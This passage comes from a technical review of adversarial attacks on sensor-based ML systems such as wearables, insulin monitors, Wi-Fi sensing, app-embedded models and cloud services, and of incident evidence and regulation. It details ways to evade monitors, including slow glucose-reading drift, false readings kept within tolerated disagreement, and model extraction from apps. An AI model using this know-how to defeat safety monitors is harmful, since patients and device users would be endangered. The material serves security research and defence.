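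The values tend to overstate the real probabilities by design, because the network's training loss penalises a low probability for the true label 20 times as heavily as a high probability for a wrong one. If an activity really has probability *p* given the remaining readings, the output that minimises this loss is 20*p* / (1 + 19*p*). A real probability of 5% gives an output of 0.51, and 31% gives 0.90. Low values are therefore reassuring, but a high value may exaggerate the problem. In the 2022 experiment, a model that used the ankle device alone recognised 97% of sitting windows, so the ankle evidently carries information that the later network does not use when the wrist is missing, and better training might help as much as another sensor.

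An attack can also succeed through a sensor with low criticality. The ankle sensor has a criticality of 0.00 for the pair arm raising and knee bending, yet attacks through it succeeded every time for that pair. Low criticality means that the system could recover if it noticed the attack and ignored the compromised sensor. Kurniawan and colleagues did not test systems designed by this rule against attacks.

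Which sensors can be compromised together matters as much as how many there are. The people in MHEALTH wore the same make of sensor unit in all three places, so a flaw in its software could expose every reading at once. Adding a fourth unit of the same make would not help. A unit with different software and its own connection to the server would be a better addition, much as using different models on different devices makes cross-device attacks harder.

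### When an attack passes the check

An attacker can both fool the classifier and pass a consistency check in several situations. In the simplest, the attacker controls both devices, for instance by breaking into the phone that collects their readings. The attacker can then send chest and wrist signals recorded from a real person sitting still, and no comparison between the two will reveal the fall.

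An attacker who controls one device can make the system report a false activity if the honest devices can't distinguish it from the true one. For example, a chest accelerometer reads about 1 g whether its wearer sits or stands. Criticality identifies these cases. Its value for sitting and standing is 0.97, which means that removing the wrist device leaves the false label almost as probable as before, so the check finds no contradiction.

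The attacker can also keep false readings within the disagreement that the check has to tolerate. Arms move independently of the chest, so a check that allows for ordinary gestures can also accept false ones. The same limit applies to industrial equipment, though two monitors fixed to one machine should normally agree more closely than two devices on a moving body.

### Safety rules for insulin monitors

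Some systems have no second sensor, but engineers know how the readings should relate to the system's actions. For example, an artificial pancreas measures blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) studied monitors that check both the readings and the pump commands, and block potentially dangerous commands.

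They wrote 12 safety rules. One says that it is unsafe to keep delivering insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. During training, the monitor paid an extra penalty whenever its answer disagreed with the rules:

$$\text{loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + w\,\lvert y - r \rvert$$

Here *y* is the monitor's output, *r* is 1 if any rule marks the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the penalty weight. The device does no extra computation after training.

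The experiments used two simulators, each with a different pump controller, and 20 simulated patients in all. The table shows the F1 scores measured without any attack.

| Monitor | OpenAPS controller | Basal-Bolus controller |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Feedforward network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Feedforward network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network | 0.93 | 0.95 |
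| Recurrent network trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Zhou and colleagues added either random noise or perturbations from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and counted how often the monitor's output changed. They ran FGSM both with full access to the monitor and through a surrogate model trained on the monitor's outputs. Training with rules reduced the share of changed outputs by up to 54.2% on average. Zhou and colleagues call the results preliminary, and FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger attack might remove much of the gain. The rules also lowered the recurrent network's F1 score on clean data by 0.07 and 0.05, which matters for a monitor that has to catch dangerous doses.

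Rules of this kind cannot verify a glucose reading. If a patient's glucose is 65 and the attacker makes the sensor report 75, the rule about values below 70 no longer applies. The method helps when a small change would have flipped the network's output without changing what the rules imply.

A forecast can substitute for a second sensor. *KnowSafe* (2023) describes a network that predicts a patient's glucose with a typical error of 0.38 mg/dL, and suggests using a mismatch between the forecast and the reading to detect a compromised sensor. An attacker could still evade this check by shifting the readings slowly. Suppose the check allows a mismatch of 1 mg/dL, makes each forecast from the latest reported reading, and receives a reading every five minutes. The attacker could then move the reported glucose by 24 mg/dL in two hours. Forecasting from readings taken hours earlier would expose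 the drift, but the forecasts would also be less accurate.

### Detecting fragile changes in Wi-Fi signals

Wi-Fi equipment can recognise gestures and activities because a moving body changes how radio signals travel through a room. NoiFi, a detector that Shahriar and colleagues presented in 2026, checks these signals for tampering. It relies on the fact that adversarial changes, unlike ordinary noise, depend on their exact arrangement.

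An autoencoder reconstructs a clean version of the incoming signal, and the software subtracts this from the original to estimate the noise. The software then makes five copies of the noise and shuffles the values in each. The classifier's internal layers convert the original noise and the shuffled copies into 512 numbers each. Shuffling ordinary noise changes these numbers only slightly, but shuffling an adversarial change removes its effect and so changes them a lot. The software raises an alarm if the average distance between the numbers for the original noise and those for the shuffled copies exceeds a threshold.

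The table shows the percentage of attacks that NoiFi caught with false alarms below 1% on UT-HAR, a set of recordings of seven human activities.

| Attack | White-box | Through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45% | 45% |
| BIM | 100% | 90% |
| PGD | 99% | 84% |
| Fixed change prepared in advance | 100% | 100% |

On recordings of a robot arm, NoiFi caught at least 93% of the attacks of each type. The weak result for FGSM matters because FGSM is the simplest attack to run. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the result to the attack's lower strength, but FGSM computed on the surrogate still fooled the UT-HAR classifier 80% of the time. If NoiFi detected successful and failed attacks at the same rate, about 44% of these attempts would both fool the classifier and escape detection.

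The main test may also have been easier than normal use. The experimenters simulated ordinary noise by shuffling the adversarial changes, and this noise by design looks much the same when the detector shuffles it again. NoiFi also did well against BIM when they simulated the noise with random spikes and short bursts instead, but a second person crossing the room would cause a more structured disturbance than either.

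The experimenters tested an attacker who knew about NoiFi and tried to keep the distance small. The harder this attacker tried to avoid detection, the less often the attack fooled the classifier, and NoiFi still detected nearly all the successful attempts. However, the attacker minimised the distance for the added change itself, while NoiFi measures the noise left over after the autoencoder has processed the signal. A better test would also search for changes that the autoencoder treats as part of the clean signal, since those would barely appear in the leftover noise.

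NoiFi takes about 10 milliseconds per input on a desktop computer with a graphics card. That is fast enough for a Wi-Fi system connected to such a computer, but it gives little indication of how fast NoiFi would run on a microcontroller.

### From stored data to working hardware

All the success and detection rates above come from stored recordings or simulations. Even the insulin experiments tested the monitors on data already collected from the simulated patients, so a false reading apparently could not affect later doses and glucose levels. These experiments measured the monitors' wrong answers but not the harm those answers could cause a patient.

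Studies of physical devices show that attackers can alter sensor readings. The criticality paper cites one study in which tampering with a fitness tracker's software changed its data, and another in which attackers with physical access could change the hardware. The 2025 preprint on single sensors cites Trippel and colleagues, who used sound to disturb accelerometers like those in phones and watches. Shahriar and colleagues credit Li and colleagues with the first practical over-the-air attack on Wi-Fi sensing, which made a system misclassify activities without disrupting normal communication.

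These attacks give very different degrees of control. Someone who controls a device's software can send any numbers, as the transfer experiments on wearables assume. Sound or radio interference has to act through the sensor, and an attacker who can disturb a reading cannot necessarily set each of 384 values to a chosen level.

Timing also limits physical attacks. Suppose a signal reaches a 50 Hz accelerometer one sample late, a delay of 20 milliseconds. Against a linear model, a ripple that changes sign with every sample would then push the score in the opposite direction to the one the attacker intended. A change that repeats twice a second would keep 97% of its effect, and one that repeats five times a second would keep 81%. Slow changes are therefore the more realistic physical threat, and smoothing leaves them in place.

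## Evidence from deployed systems, practitioner surveys and official guidance

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, mostly on stored recordings, simulators or their own equipment. Reviews of real incidents contain no confirmed case of anyone using an adversarial example to deceive a wearable, medical sensor or industrial monitor in service, although such an attack would be hard to notice.

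### The incident record

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine-learned systems use simple tactics. In a February 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it relies on earlier work and does not report a new search.

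In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris examined eight supposedly real-world attacks in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Several were academic demonstrations with no obvious criminal use. The case most relevant to sensor products involved antivirus software from Cylance. Outsiders reverse-engineered the program and recovered its list of trusted files. When they added text from trusted files to malicious ones, the detector classified the malicious files as harmless. Raff and colleagues class this as a flaw that outsiders reported to Cylance, which may never have faced a criminal attack of this kind.

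Researchers have not demonstrated the full attack on a wearable either. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, surveys 127 papers published from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 42 concern time series and activity recognition, and 15 concern defences. The survey lists attacks on Wi-Fi and radar sensing that worked on real hardware, but found no physically tested attack on wearable motion sensors. It rates the realism of each paper's assumed attacker from 1 to 3, with an average of 1.7. Its individual figures need checking against the original papers. For example, it gives a range of 0% to 80% for transfer between body positions, but untargeted attacks reached 98% in the wearable study.

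### Why an attack could go unnoticed

A watch that classifies 45,000 windows a day with 95% accuracy makes 2,250 mistakes a day without any attacker. An attacker who needs one false label adds only one mistake to that total. If the watch discards its raw readings, there is also nothing to investigate. If an attack caused a fall detector to miss a fall, the manufacturer would probably count it among the 7 in 1,000 falls it expects the detector to miss.

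Practitioners also find it hard to tell an attack from a malfunction. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 machine learning practitioners, 24 of whom (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Two involved tampering with training data, and three involved misleading inputs. One of those three concerned job seekers who flooded a recruitment system to improve their results. The other two concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted were deliberately caused. Nine more replies were too vague to classify.

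Grosse and colleagues' sample included 18 people from healthcare. Even if all 18 had looked for adversarial examples and found none, up to about 15% of healthcare organisations could still be affected, at 95% confidence and assuming a random sample. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities.

The lack of known incidents is more informative for phishing and spam than for embedded sensors, because companies in those fields employ analysts to examine suspicious cases, and successful attacks cause losses that someone notices. There is little comparable monitoring of windows of accelerometer data.

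### Models taken from phone apps

Attacking a product is much easier with a copy of its model, and phone apps give some idea of how often attackers can get one. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from one US and two Chinese app stores. It found 1,468 that ran machine-learned models on the phone, and 602 of these (41%) stored the models without encryption. The real number of apps with models was probably higher, since the detection software missed 30 of 219 known examples in a test.

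Encryption often failed to protect models in apps that used it. A phone has to decrypt a model before running it, so Sun and colleagues ran the apps and searched the phone's memory. They report extracting models from 66% of the protected apps, presumably meaning 66% of those they ran, since they also report that the 18 different models they extracted appear in 347 apps, or 43% of all the protected apps. Because so many apps use the same purchased model, stealing it from one app exposes the others.

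An attacker who has the model file may still be unable to compute gradients directly. TensorFlow Lite, a common format for models on phones, currently has no official tool for converting a model back into a trainable form. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, instead found a similar public model and used it as the surrogate. Their attacks succeeded on all ten apps they tried.

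Huang and Chen (2022) improved the surrogate in *Smart App Attack*. Their software compares the layers of the app's model with those of public pretrained models to find the one the developer started from. It then checks which layers still have their original weights to work out how the developer adapted the model. Finally, it retrains the public model in the same way to recognise one chosen class, and computes adversarial examples on the retrained model. These fooled the models in 38 of 53 apps (71.7%), including apps for recognising skin cancer and traffic signs.

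This is field evidence that shared pretraining is dangerous, as the comparison of deepfake detectors also suggested. Huang and Chen selected all 53 apps because they were adapted from public models, so the rate applies only to apps of that kind. A manufacturer that trains its own network from scratch would not be exposed to this particular method.

*Beyond the Model* (2023) describes an attack that inserted malicious code into 261 of 320 apps that used Google's ML Kit. The code alters the input before it reaches the model, so the attacker needs no adversarial example and no knowledge of the network. The attack works only if the victim runs the altered app. A more robust or more unusual model would not help, because the attacker can replace the input altogether.

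| Study | Apps tested | What the researchers did | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1,468 with on-device models | Looked for unencrypted models | 602 (41%) |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | Attacked through a similar public model | 10 (100%) |
| Huang and Chen | 53 adapted from public models | Attacked through a retrained public model | 38 (71.7%) |
| *Beyond the Model* | 320 using ML Kit | Inserted code ahead of the model | 261 (81.6%) |

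All four studies cover Android apps, and none measured whether software is easier or harder to extract from a watch or factory sensor.

### Transfer attacks on cloud services

Some sensor products keep the model on a server, where customers have no direct access to it. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested attacks built on surrogate models against commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. The researchers trained the surrogates on about 4,000 photographs from ten classes, then altered the same 200 images with each of 180 combinations of network, training method and attack.

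| Service | Correct label missing from the answer | Surrogate's wrong label in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

A service can return several labels for one image, so its answer may include both the correct label and the surrogate's wrong one. This is why Alibaba's second figure can be higher than its first. The researchers warn against using the figures to rank the services, because the results depend on the chosen classes and on how labels were matched.

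The cloud rates count every altered image, including any that the service would have misclassified without an attack. The success score used for wearables excludes those images, so the cloud rates would be somewhat lower by that measure. But the cloud rates are also averages over good and bad settings, so an attacker who chose the method well would do better than the rates in the table. FGSM's success rate was about 12 percentage points higher than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also transferred badly between wearables.

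These services had private training data and undisclosed networks, and most attacks on them failed. That fits the advice to keep data private, but the study cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the networks. It also shows that an attacker with a few thousand photographs can cause some errors in a model trained on far more. Against a service that sorted faces into two genders, attacks succeeded at average rates between 2.8% and 11.7%.

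### How practitioners rank the threat

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, asked 28 organisations, five of them in healthcare, which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning (tampering with training data), six chose model theft, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical-world adversarial examples. The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that physical attacks ranked low because these organisations did not make things like cars or drones. A maker of wearables might answer differently.

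Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely an attack was within the next 12 months. The likelihood was low or very low according to 49.6% of them, and high or very high according to 17.2%. In response to an open question about their most pressing security problems, participants named evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) three times and conventional security problems, such as access control, 35 times.

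When explaining why they dismissed evasion, eleven participants said an attacker could not reach the input data, ten said the attack did not apply to their use of AI, and seven said nobody would have a motive. The first reason is sound for a model that runs on internal company data, but much weaker for a watch, because the customer owns the sensor and can take it apart.

Low rankings may also reflect unfamiliarity. Only five of the organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and participants in the larger survey who knew more about such attacks were more concerned about them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that concern was linked to a background in security, but not significantly to one in machine learning. Its survey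 covered only 12 professionals, too few to rule out a link with machine learning.

### Simple tactics are usually enough

Apruzzese and colleagues studied what attackers do in practice, using data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to check them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

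Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the ranking by queries ignored how long people had worked. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers on attacking machine learning, of which only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

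Attackers can take similar shortcuts with wearables. Someone can fake exercise for an insurance discount by swinging the watch on a string, or stop a fall detector from calling for help by taking it off the victim's wrist. An adversarial example becomes attractive when the attacker needs to act at a distance, on many devices, or without leaving an obvious sign.

An attacker can also find adversarial examples without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests doing this with a random search similar to Square Attack. Apruzzese and colleagues end their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer that they cannot prove it yet.

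They conclude that defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge still have value, because such attackers are more common. By that standard, a defence that fails against an adaptive attack can be worth having if it requires few resources and its maker does not overstate its effectiveness.

### When a rare attack justifies a defence

The obvious reply to the argument from low frequency is that risk also depends on harm. Raff and colleagues define it as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and use this to decide when a robust model is worth having. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *p* the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model and that no attack fools the robust one, which still makes its ordinary errors. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is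 better when

$$p A > z$$

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs under attack, the robust model may lose up to 0.95 points of accuracy.

If an error caused by an attack costs *c*ₐ and an ordinary error costs *c*ₙ, the same assumptions give the condition

$$\frac{c_a}{c_n} > \frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,(A-z)}$$

In the first wearable test of adversarial training, *A* was 95.1% and *z* was 13.2 points. If attackers altered one window in a million (one every 22 days on the watch described earlier), a successful attack would have to do about 160,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is conceivable if the attack hides a fall and the ordinary error labels a few seconds of sitting as standing.

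But a less accurate fall detector also misses more falls when there is no attack, and those misses do just as much harm. For the detector that catches 99.3% of falls, a defence that lowered this rate by one percentage point would prevent more missed falls than it caused only if attackers tried to hide more than about 1 in 100 falls. There is no evidence in the incident record of a rate near that. For this kind of product, the severity of the harm therefore mainly supports defences that do not reduce sensitivity.

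Past attack rates may also be a poor guide to future ones. If every unit runs the same model, a published attack could become common within days, while retraining and validating a replacement model could take months.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust models and can manage the risk with measures such as frequent retraining, access limits, and expert checks of randomly chosen predictions. If experts checked 1,000 predictions and found no attack, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of inputs were adversarial. Such checks would be practical for heart traces but barely feasible for accelerometer windows.

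They make an exception for models that reach end users, where a motivated attacker can reverse-engineer the product. Wearables fall under that exception, and the app studies show how easily an attacker can sometimes obtain a model. One response is to use different models on different devices.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the most promising defences against evasion, and warns that they reduce accuracy or need a lot of computation.

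Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in water and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act put medical devices that need an outside assessment in the second group. An ordinary step counter would probably not be in either group.

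The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices, and in January 2025 it published draft guidance on devices that use AI. The draft lists model evasion as a threat. FDA guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities after sale.

| Text | Diversity | Testing | Monitoring |
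|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Not among its main defences against evasion | Strong adaptive attacks | Not a main theme |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Redundancy, as protection against faults | Left mainly to other articles | Measures to detect and respond to attacks |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Not a main theme | Security tests, including attempted break-ins | Vulnerabilities found after sale |
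| FDA draft on AI devices | Data that represent the intended patients | Performance in different patient groups | Performance in use |

The four texts overlap little with the guidelines from the wearable study. The FDA draft also favours varied data, but it does so to make devices work for all patients and does not present variety as a defence against transfer attacks. None of the four recommends a different model on each device. They also set no perturbation budget or maximum success score, so a manufacturer has to choose and justify both.

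Separate FDA guidance, finalized in December 2024, could make varied models easier to approve. It lets a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes to an AI model and the tests each change must pass, and the changes may differ between devices. The guidance is meant for adapting models to clinics and patients, so a manufacturer varying its models for security would have to show that each variant stayed as safe and effective as the original.
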